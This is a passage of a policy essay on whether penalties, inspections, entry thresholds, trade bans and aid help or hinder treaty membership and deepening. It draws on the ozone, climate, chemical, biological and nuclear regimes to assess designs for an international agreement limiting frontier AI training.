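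Hardness lowered the chance that a given country would ratify in a given year by only 0.1 percentage points, but the effect can add up because countries ratified in fewer than 1 percent of the observations. Suppose each of 160 countries has a 1 percent chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year. After twenty years, about 29 will have joined. With odds 24 percent lower, about 23 will have joined, a fifth fewer. This is not far from the 30 percent reduction the earlier study found for quantified targets.

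The total effect could be larger, because governments follow one another. Spilker and Koubi found that a country was much more likely to ratify a treaty that many others had already ratified, but they held this influence constant when they estimated the effect of hardness. A hard treaty that loses some early members may also lose countries that would have followed them.

Peacock and colleagues used a narrower definition, closer to what the enforcement school means. They counted a treaty as having hard enforcement only if members could respond to a breach with sanctions or by revoking the treaty. The odds of signature were about 85 percent lower for these treaties than for the rest. But more demanding environmental obligations raised the odds, the reverse of the earlier finding about quantified targets.

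The study by Peacock and colleagues is the strongest statistical evidence that real penalties keep states away, but its sample included treaties that most states could not sign, such as the environmental agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States. If small closed groups are more willing to write sanctions into their treaties, treaties with sanctions will tend to have fewer signatures even if the sanctions deter no one. The study controlled for whether each treaty was open to all states, but a single yes-or-no measure may not remove the problem.

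The three studies' results can be consistent. Most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be too weak to worry governments, which would explain why a broad measure of enforcement shows no effect while a measure limited to sanctions shows a large one. If so, the broad result is weak evidence about an AI treaty with inspections and the threat of losing chips, which would fall under the narrower definition.

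### Entry thresholds and other ways to attract members

A threshold for entry into force can also make a treaty safer to join, because a government that ratifies early has no duties until enough others ratify too. According to Bellelli and colleagues, a 2012 study of 55 agreements by Leinaweaver found that those with thresholds attracted more ratifications, and those with precise targets did too. Both features may have made the commitment more credible. The result for targets contradicts that of Bernauer and colleagues, possibly because Leinaweaver's sample was smaller and included regional agreements.

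In the earlier model of ten states, joining a treaty that required 5 units of restraint from each member left a state 8 points worse off if the others would carry on without it. If the treaty took effect only when all ten had ratified, a state would have a strong reason to join, because it would get 37.5 points by joining and only 9.5 by refusing and preventing the treaty from starting. But the other nine would get 33.5 each if they went ahead without it, so the tenth state may expect them to lower the threshold, just as a member that leaves may expect the others not to dissolve the treaty. A threshold works best when it requires ratification by states whose absence would make the treaty pointless.

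Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, also found that regional agreements were two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones. They stressed the importance of securing key countries early. Neighbours often share a problem and have fewer interests to reconcile. Large AI developers are not concentrated in one region, so the regional finding offers little help in getting the most important states to join an AI treaty.

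Restrictions aimed partly at outsiders may also encourage states to join. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those with restrictions on economic activity tended to have more amendments and accessions. The proposed explanation is that companies in non-member countries press their governments to join. A climate club would use the same incentive.

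Strong enforcement has not always kept agreements from growing. Of the fifty environmental agreements that Downs studied, seven began with limited membership and much stronger enforcement than agreements designed to include everyone. Their membership grew by an average of 308 percent, a rate that would take an agreement from six members to about 24. However, a small group needs few new members to grow by a large percentage, and one or two fast-growing agreements can greatly raise an average of seven.

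Politics outside a treaty can affect who joins more than the treaty's terms do. McLean and Stone found that European countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol together, and that most of the other participants received selective incentives from the European Union, such as the prospect of joining it. The outcome of the bargaining over the protocol, they found, did not affect ratification. Someone who studied only the treaty's text could therefore credit its clauses with attracting members that the European Union had won over.

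### Clauses without force and treaties that never existed

Recording only whether a treaty has an enforcement clause can misrepresent the penalties governments expect. Bernauer and colleagues cited the Kyoto Protocol's Subsidiary Body for Implementation as an example of monitoring and enforcement, as did Spilker and Koubi, but a government could reasonably see such a committee as much less threatening than trade sanctions. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most of the clauses they counted were little more than nominal, and they could not reliably grade the clauses' strength across so many different treaties.

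Readers can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking penalties that a treaty leaves unwritten, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Koremenos contrasts it with the coffee agreements that began in the early 1960s, which set out punishments in great detail. Someone who relied on the texts alone would wrongly conclude that states faced harsher penalties for exceeding a coffee quota than for seeking a nuclear weapon.

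A larger problem is that the data contain only treaties that governments concluded. Negotiators usually have some idea which penalties would drive important states away, and they avoid those penalties. In the first example, they would keep the penalty below 120. A researcher who then compared treaties with penalties of 30 and 90 would find that severity made no difference to membership, but the comparison would not show what would happen at 150.

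Bernauer and colleagues answered that if negotiators removed everything states disliked, ratifications would not vary so much between treaties. They also repeated their analysis separately for groups such as rich countries, populous countries and democracies, and their main results held. These tests are reasonable but not conclusive. Negotiators might remove the harshest penalties but leave disagreements over targets and money unresolved, and membership would then still vary. Bernauer and colleagues themselves thought they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states from joining, and perhaps also how much monitoring and enforcement do.

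All these statistics come from environmental treaties, whose members cannot sensibly punish a polluter by polluting more. Spilker and Koubi expected their findings to apply to human rights too, but less to areas where states can retaliate in kind, such as trade. An AI treaty might resemble an environmental one in this respect, but it would also have much in common with arms control, which these studies do not cover. In arms control, the obligations alone can be enough to keep a state from joining. India and China initially refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its text contained no punishment.

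Finally, counting ratifications gives every state the same weight. If 150 countries ratified a treaty and only the United States stayed out because of its penalty clause, the total would be less than 1 percent lower, a difference too small for a statistical model to detect. The separate results for rich and populous countries reduce this problem only slightly, because even the top tenth of countries includes almost twenty states, and an AI treaty could depend on two.

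One of those two, the United States, also has an unusually difficult ratification procedure, because its Constitution requires the support of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty. Spilker and Koubi found that the odds of ratification were about a third lower in countries that required more than a simple majority in the legislature, and that the United States alone did not account for this. In their model, a soft treaty in a country that required a simple majority was more than twice as likely to be ratified as a hard treaty in a country that required a larger one. American negotiators would therefore have to consider whether 67 senators would accept a penalty clause, even if their own government and every other member already had.

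## Do shallow environmental treaties grow deeper?

A treaty that nearly every country ratifies can still change very little. Supporters of wide membership accept weak terms because they expect members to strengthen them later. The ozone and climate treaties are the best-known tests of that expectation. Both began with framework conventions, adopted in 1985 and 1992 respectively, that set no binding limits on pollution. Since then, governments have almost ended production of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions have risen well above their 1992 level.

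### From the Vienna Convention to a ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments could not agree on limits, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than doing research and sharing information. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and its members repeatedly tightened it.

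| Year | Decision | Main obligation for industrialized countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperate on research; no limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve CFC use from its 1986 level by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | London changes | End CFC use by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End CFC use by 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of substitutes that warm the climate, by 85 percent by 2036 |

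Members could move this quickly partly because a two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadline for ending the use of a chemical the protocol already covers. The new deadline binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a government that held out knew the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

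This history supports the wide-membership position less than it first seems to. The Vienna Convention was shallow but not broad, since fewer than thirty governments signed it. The Montreal Protocol also began with about thirty members, and its first version already required them to halve their use of CFCs. The protocol became almost universal only after it had become demanding. That is closer to the path Downs recommended, in which a small group adopts strict rules and then admits others, than to one in which nearly everyone joins on light terms that later get stricter.

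The convention may still have helped. It gave governments a forum, shared research and a procedure for adopting protocols, so they did not have to start from nothing when the evidence worsened. They went from promising research to agreeing on a binding 50 percent cut in two and a half years.

### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

The protocol penalized non-members from the start. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and the London changes added a ban on exports to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A company therefore had little to gain by moving its CFC factory to a non-member country, because it could not sell to members from there. As membership grew, non-members had fewer countries to trade CFCs with.

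Members could exempt an outsider that proved it was keeping to the limits. The penalty therefore targeted conduct, and a government with political reasons for staying out could avoid it by following the rules.

Barrett has argued that the trade ban was central to the protocol's success. The ban was in the text from the start, but China and India still stayed out at first. Both made their own CFCs, expected to sell many more refrigerators at home, and pointed out that rich countries had caused most of the damage. The protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year delay each cut by ten years, which postponed the expense but did not cover it.

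In 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Industrialized countries promised $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, making them the first UN treaties to reach universal ratification.

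The order of events suggests that the threat to trade was not enough to bring in large countries with their own CFC industries, and that the money was decisive. But the money might not have been enough without the trade ban. Without the ban, China and India could have held out for a larger sum, and other countries might have stayed out to attract the factories that members were closing. The ozone case fits the later statistical finding that assistance to developing countries raises ratifications more than any other treaty feature.

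### Substitutes for CFCs

More fundamentally, the treaty may not have mattered at all. Downs thought that states usually come to want more cooperation because technology and prices change, and he gave CFCs as an example. The United States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs in 1985, and its main manufacturers quickly developed acceptable substitutes in response to the evidence of harm. Powerful firms such as DuPont and Allied Signal then had a strong incentive to lobby for a treaty that would eliminate CFCs.

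National interest also gave countries a reason to cut CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the United States would gain many times what it spent on cutting them even if no other country did the same, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. A government in that position has little reason to free ride. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest, without any effect from the treaty.

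However, the substitutes existed partly because of regulation. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and shelved most of the work around 1980, when new American rules on CFCs seemed less likely. In 1986, with treaty talks under way, the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The main replacement in refrigerators also cost more than the CFC, so manufacturers had no commercial reason to switch while the CFC was legal. American firms also had reason to prefer a treaty to a domestic law, because their European and Japanese competitors could have kept using CFCs if Congress had restricted them only in the United States.

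Technology probably explains why the United States led and why the cuts deepened so quickly, but it does much less to explain why China, India and more than a hundred other countries gave up a cheaper chemical. Murdoch and Sandler's argument also concerns the early cuts, when the treaty required the least.

The AI equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a way to get most of the benefits of very large training runs without the danger. If leading developers owned such a method, they might lobby for a limit that their rivals would find harder to meet. Developers would not have the same reason to support a limit that made everyone's models less capable.

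### Russia's missed deadline and the return of CFC-11

When a country broke the rules of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, diplomats usually began with negotiation and kept penalties in reserve. A committee of ten member countries examines each case. All the countries in the treaty can then jointly decide to offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in CFCs.

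In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other members that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russia still had large CFC factories it could not afford to replace. The other members supported international aid for Russia on condition that it supplied data and a timetable. They also restricted its CFC exports to certain other former Soviet states. They adopted the decision over Russia's objection. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, and a group of donor governments then paid to convert or close factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

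Members combined aid with pressure, and it is hard to say which did more to end Russia's breach. The managerial school can point out that the breach came from a lack of money and that aid ended it, but the aid had conditions, and the limit on exports reduced what Russia could earn by delaying. Members could also tolerate a delay, because a few more years of Russian production slowed the recovery of the ozone layer without reversing it.

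The next serious breach was hidden. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at a US government agency, and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was probably making it illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives. Researchers then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

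Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and the global total had fallen sharply. Other members pressed China for information but did not suspend its rights or restrict its trade. China had the administrative capacity to act once outsiders had identified the problem, and little reason to harm its reputation by protecting a few small companies.

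The official reports had not revealed the emissions, which continued for about five years before anyone published evidence of them. That delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, which recovers over decades. A developer who exceeded a limit on AI training for five years could build several generations of models. Its government might also be far more reluctant to intervene than China's was over foam, especially if it had ordered the training.

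### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

The climate treaties started with much wider membership. Every country eventually joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the United States was the first industrialized country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The convention gave industrialized countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

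The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was supposed to be the deeper second step. It set a target for industrialized countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent each. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

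A few months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The first ozone limits had also exempted developing countries, but only for ten years, and the trade ban had removed the advantage of moving production abroad. Kyoto gave American companies no such protection.

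The refusal also changed the bargaining among the other countries. Kyoto could enter into force only after industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, reaching 55 percent required Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. An entry threshold can reassure early members, but it also lets a late one demand more in return for ratifying.

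Kyoto's members agreed in 2001 on a penalty for breaking the rules. For every tonne by which a country exceeded its limit, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back on course and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. For example, a country that emitted 600 tonnes with an allowance of 500 would lose 130 tonnes from its next allowance. If that allowance had been set at 480 tonnes, the country would have 350 left.

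This penalty was more like a loan than a fine. If five years separate the two periods, repaying 1.3 tonnes for each tonne borrowed amounts to about 5.4 percent interest a year. A government that expected the cost of cutting emissions to fall by a quarter in those five years would save money by waiting. The penalty also depended on a future allowance that the country would help to negotiate. The country could ask for 610 tonnes instead of 480 to cancel the deduction, or refuse to accept another target.

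Canada avoided the penalty by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. By 2011 its emissions were well above 1990 levels, and its environment minister said that meeting the target would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on permits. Canada gave notice that December and left a year later, just before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but declined targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period did not enter into force until the last day of that period.

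Every country that stayed bound by its first Kyoto target met it, in some cases by buying permits. As with much good compliance, this was partly because the terms were easy, since emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had already collapsed. The United States and Canada would have had to make large changes to meet their targets, and the United States never joined while Canada left. Kyoto is poor evidence that penalties fail, because no country faced a penalty that was hard to avoid. It does suggest that negotiators cannot deepen a broad treaty simply by writing stricter targets into a protocol.

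### Self-chosen targets under Paris

Governments went back to light terms in the Paris Agreement of 2015, which almost every country joined. Its goal is to keep warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country designs its own emissions plan and is supposed to make it more ambitious every five years, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. A committee reviews compliance, but under the agreement it may not be adversarial or punitive.

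Countries submit new plans under the Paris Agreement every five years, so it directly tests whether light commitments grow. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans, according to a draft decision from the UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The table compares what the latest pledges would achieve with what two temperature goals require. The figures come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The 1.5°C path allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling, because UNEP no longer thinks a substantial overshoot can be avoided.

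| | Change in world emissions from 2025 to 2030 | Change from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 even if governments fully delivered on the pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies. The 0.2°C difference roughly measures what governments have promised beyond what they are already doing. It may understate what Paris has achieved, since some current policies might not exist without earlier pledges.

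Projected warming has fallen since 2015, from more than 4°C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement to 2.6°C today, according to the UNFCCC draft. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that growth in world emissions also slowed, from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016.

Not all of the apparent progress is due to the Paris Agreement. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and they would have replaced some coal and gas without any treaty. UNEP's assessment is that climate policies have also reduced emissions, but governments might have adopted some of them anyway. Some of the apparent progress also comes from projections that were too pessimistic about technology. CFC substitutes raise the same difficulty, but cheap substitutes for many uses of fossil fuels have been available only in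 recent years.

Recent rounds of pledges have added little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that the new plans had barely changed the outlook, after allowing for changes in method and the expected American withdrawal. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the outlook was about 0.1°C worse a year later, which UNEP blamed on that withdrawal and on revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, concluded that collective action had stalled for five years in a row. So the regular updates have taken place, but they have not steadily raised ambition as intended.

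The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first withdrew under President Trump, and President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office in 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The United States has since given notice that it will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave the convention.

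The Paris Agreement's light terms made it easy for the United States to return as well as to leave. Biden could rejoin without a Senate vote, partly because the agreement contains no binding emissions targets. Only members of the UN climate convention can belong to Paris, so a future president would first have to bring the United States back into the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether that step would need new Senate approval.

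Other governments did not follow the United States out. Downs had suggested that when one member of an environmental treaty persistently breaks its rules, others may police their own industries less strictly to avoid losing business. That does not seem to have happened on a large scale so far. Borenstein, citing UNEP, reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, while the other large economies either cut their carbon pollution or slowed its growth. Chayes and Chayes would have expected this, because they thought a group that benefits from its own restraint can tolerate some free riding. But members that tolerate a large free rider still have to make up for what it does not contribute, and so far they have not.

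Consensus decision-making has also made it hard to strengthen the rules. At the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the hosts proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). These governments wanted a stronger text, but their veto left them with no pact. Smaller groups made more progress outside the negotiations. For example, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

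### Fourteen soft agreements and seven strict ones

Ozone and climate are only two cases, and each side in the debate can cite the one that supports it. Downs tried a broader comparison using his set of fifty environmental agreements. He compared the seven that began small and strict with fourteen that at signing had all the features transformationalists recommend.

The strict agreements had achieved more. On Downs's scale of depth, the median strict agreement scored 53 percent higher than the median soft one. Nearly a third of the soft agreements, four or five of the fourteen, appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference between strict and soft agreements remained statistically significant after Downs allowed for the size of the group. Size matters because small groups find it easier to agree on demanding rules. The Scandinavian countries, for instance, can usually go further than Western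 and Eastern Europe together. The strict agreements also expanded their membership by an average of 308 percent.

Downs concluded that small, strict agreements may be better at growing larger than large, soft ones are at growing deeper. His results point that way, but there are several reasons not to rely on them too heavily:

- Governments chose which kind of agreement to make. The keenest may have chosen to start small and strict, and they would have made larger changes under any treaty.
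- The 308 percent refers to membership. It does not show that the strict agreements became more demanding, or that they stayed as demanding while they grew.
- The crude depth scores include improvements that technology or economic decline would have brought anyway.
- With only twenty-one agreements, moving two or three from one group to the other could change the result. A correction for size is also fragile in a sample this small.

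The study is better evidence against a strong version of the transformationalist claim than for a general rule. If regular meetings reliably made states want more cooperation, fewer soft agreements would have achieved nothing. But nine or ten of the fourteen did achieve something, and Downs did not claim that starting small would always be better or even possible.

Downs also expected enforcement to become more important as environmental treaties matured, and thought it would probably matter more in thirty years' time. He argued that new institutions tend to begin with statements of principle that nobody gains by breaking, and need penalties once they attempt more. Almost thirty years later, climate negotiators have gone the opposite way, from Kyoto's weak penalty to none. That could mean Downs was wrong about how treaties develop, or that climate treaties are not yet demanding enough for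 his prediction to apply.

### Conditions for deepening

Ozone negotiators had an easier problem than climate negotiators, so the climate treaties' design is not to blame for all of the difference in results. A few dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the ozone negotiations affected one industry's products. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country. The first round of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund was worth at most $240 million, whereas governments in Antalya could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for helping countries adapt to climate change.

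Still, the two histories suggest that a light treaty is likely to become demanding only if the country that matters most wants stricter rules, or at least has companies that expect to profit from them. The United States was the largest user of CFCs and pushed for the Montreal Protocol. On climate, it has repeatedly refused or abandoned commitments, and further meetings have not changed its position for long. A broad convention can give a country that wants stricter rules a place to pursue them, but it has not reliably led countries to want them.

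Members also need a way to tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty. Under the ozone treaty, members can vote to bring deadlines forward, and the earlier dates have bound everyone within months. Each step in the climate talks has needed consensus, a new ratification or a new voluntary pledge, each of which gives a reluctant government another chance to refuse. Negotiators could most easily secure a voting rule like the ozone treaty's at the start, when nobody knows who will be outvoted, but the rule might deter some governments from joining.

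As the ozone treaty's demands increased, its trade ban made staying out less attractive and its Multilateral Fund made joining affordable. The climate treaties offered poorer countries some finance, but a country that stayed out or left lost very little. The Paris Agreement kept nearly all its members partly because it required so little of them, and when the United States wanted to do even less, it could leave without penalty.

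Only a few companies make advanced chips or train the largest AI models, just as only a few made most CFCs, so a first agreement could be small and still cover most of the activity that matters. But in 1987 the leading CFC producers could sell a replacement, while the leading AI developers would be giving up the product they compete to build. Governments also had time to learn. Industrialized countries took nine years after the Montreal Protocol to end CFC use, which was fast for a treaty. An AI convention that began with principles would need its first binding limit much sooner, and its original text would probably need to set a date for that limit.

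## What inspections and penalties achieved in arms control

Arms control resembles a limit on AI training more closely than ozone or climate policy does, because a government that cheats may gain a military advantage over those that comply. It also offers a natural comparison between two treaties. Each bans an entire class of weapon and has nearly every country as a member, but only one has inspectors.

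### Biological and chemical weapons

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention as possible models for AI agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has almost 190 members and no inspection body. Members report annually on their own activities, consult one another about suspicions, and can complain to the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their weapons.

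The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty at the start and secretly built a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States, which suspected a breach, had no right to send inspectors. Defectors began to reveal the extent of the programme in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. No government took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council received its first formal complaint under the treaty in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting military laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

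Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits to laboratories would not catch cheats but could expose commercial and defence secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023. The original deadline was 2007, but other members tolerated the delay because the United States and Russia were visibly making progress. The tonnage overstates what the treaty achieved, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and the two superpowers had agreed on deep cuts in 1990. The inspectors mainly helped by assuring each of the two countries that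 the other was really making the cuts.

The treaty's strictest provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to search any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the 41-member Executive Council, voting within 12 hours, can stop the search. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of a search may deter cheating, or members may think a request is too risky. A guilty state has several days to clear a site, an inspection that finds nothing looks like an acquittal, and the accused state may demand a search in return. The second explanation is more convincing, because members have not requested a search even of countries they publicly accused of using chemical weapons.

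The treaty also bars members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has covered a second list that includes some industrial ingredients. American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. They lobbied for the treaty even though inspectors would visit their plants. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

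The chemical treaty attracted slightly more members than the biological one, even though it required inspections and opened two decades later. Membership was easy for most governments, which had no chemical weapons to give up and few plants to inspect. Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed out despite the trade limits. The comparison also doesn't show that inspectors would have done as well with biological weapons, because a biological programme can fit inside a laboratory that also makes vaccines, whereas a chemical arsenal fills warehouses.

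### Syria and Russia

Syria was also outside the chemical treaty until 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that it then joined under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them by mid-2014. The threat of force had brought a reluctant state into a strict treaty and led it to give up most of its arsenal. But Syria had not declared everything, and investigators for the UN and the OPCW later found that its forces had used chlorine and sarin after it joined.

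In 2013 the Security Council promised to impose measures if Syria broke the rules. Russia vetoed sanctions in February 2017 and an extension of the investigators' mandate later that year. OPCW members could still act because their annual conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office.

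The suspension was a mild penalty and did not change the conduct of President Bashar al-Assad's government. Syria's cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that the new government let the OPCW re-establish a continuous presence in the country. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Because of the suspension, the new government had something to gain by cooperating.

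The treaty's members did less about Russia. Britain accused it of using the nerve agent Novichok in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in England. In 2020 laboratories found an agent from the same family in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States has also accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denied all of it. Western governments acted outside the treaty, imposing sanctions and expelling more than 150 diplomats. Within the OPCW, Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023 but kept its vote in the conference.

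### The nuclear bargain

Governments first tried to control nuclear weapons with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead.

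The NPT took effect in 1970. All its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Because the duties differ, the treaty can place heavy duties on most members and still include the main nuclear powers. It has 191 members, counting North Korea, whose status is in dispute. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

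The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Many members had never wanted a bomb, and others relied on a superpower for protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear work by threatening to withdraw support they depended on. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that such threats work mostly before sanctions are imposed, because governments that depend on the United States tend to give up early. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on more independent and determined governments, and a count of failed sanctions would understate how much the threat achieves.

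The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires states to provide more information and lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought it into force, so a treaty with wide membership acquired stricter inspections. But the protocol is voluntary, and a government that wants to conceal nuclear work can decline it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

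India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. After India's first test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused most nuclear sales to states that did not accept inspections of all their facilities. In 2008 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, persuaded the group to exempt it. After decades under the penalty, India gained access to most of the trade without giving up its weapons. A large country that refused to join an AI agreement might hope that the members would eventually grant it a similar exemption.

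### When the Security Council divides

The IAEA's 35-member board can find a state in breach and report it to the Security Council, but the agency can't punish the state. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, so the effect of a report depends on whether a permanent member protects the accused.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The UN Security Council only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 the United States promised it fuel and two civilian reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium work.

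That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea revived its old withdrawal notice and claimed that it could leave the treaty the next day. The IAEA reported it to the Council again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Repeated sanctions then failed to stop five more tests, and in 2024 Russia vetoed an extension of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

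The NPT requires a member that withdraws to give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events that justify leaving. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not given inspectors access. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting AI, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken. Members could then leave before an outsider had time to overtake them, but a member could also use those months to prepare a prohibited training run and leave lawfully before starting it.

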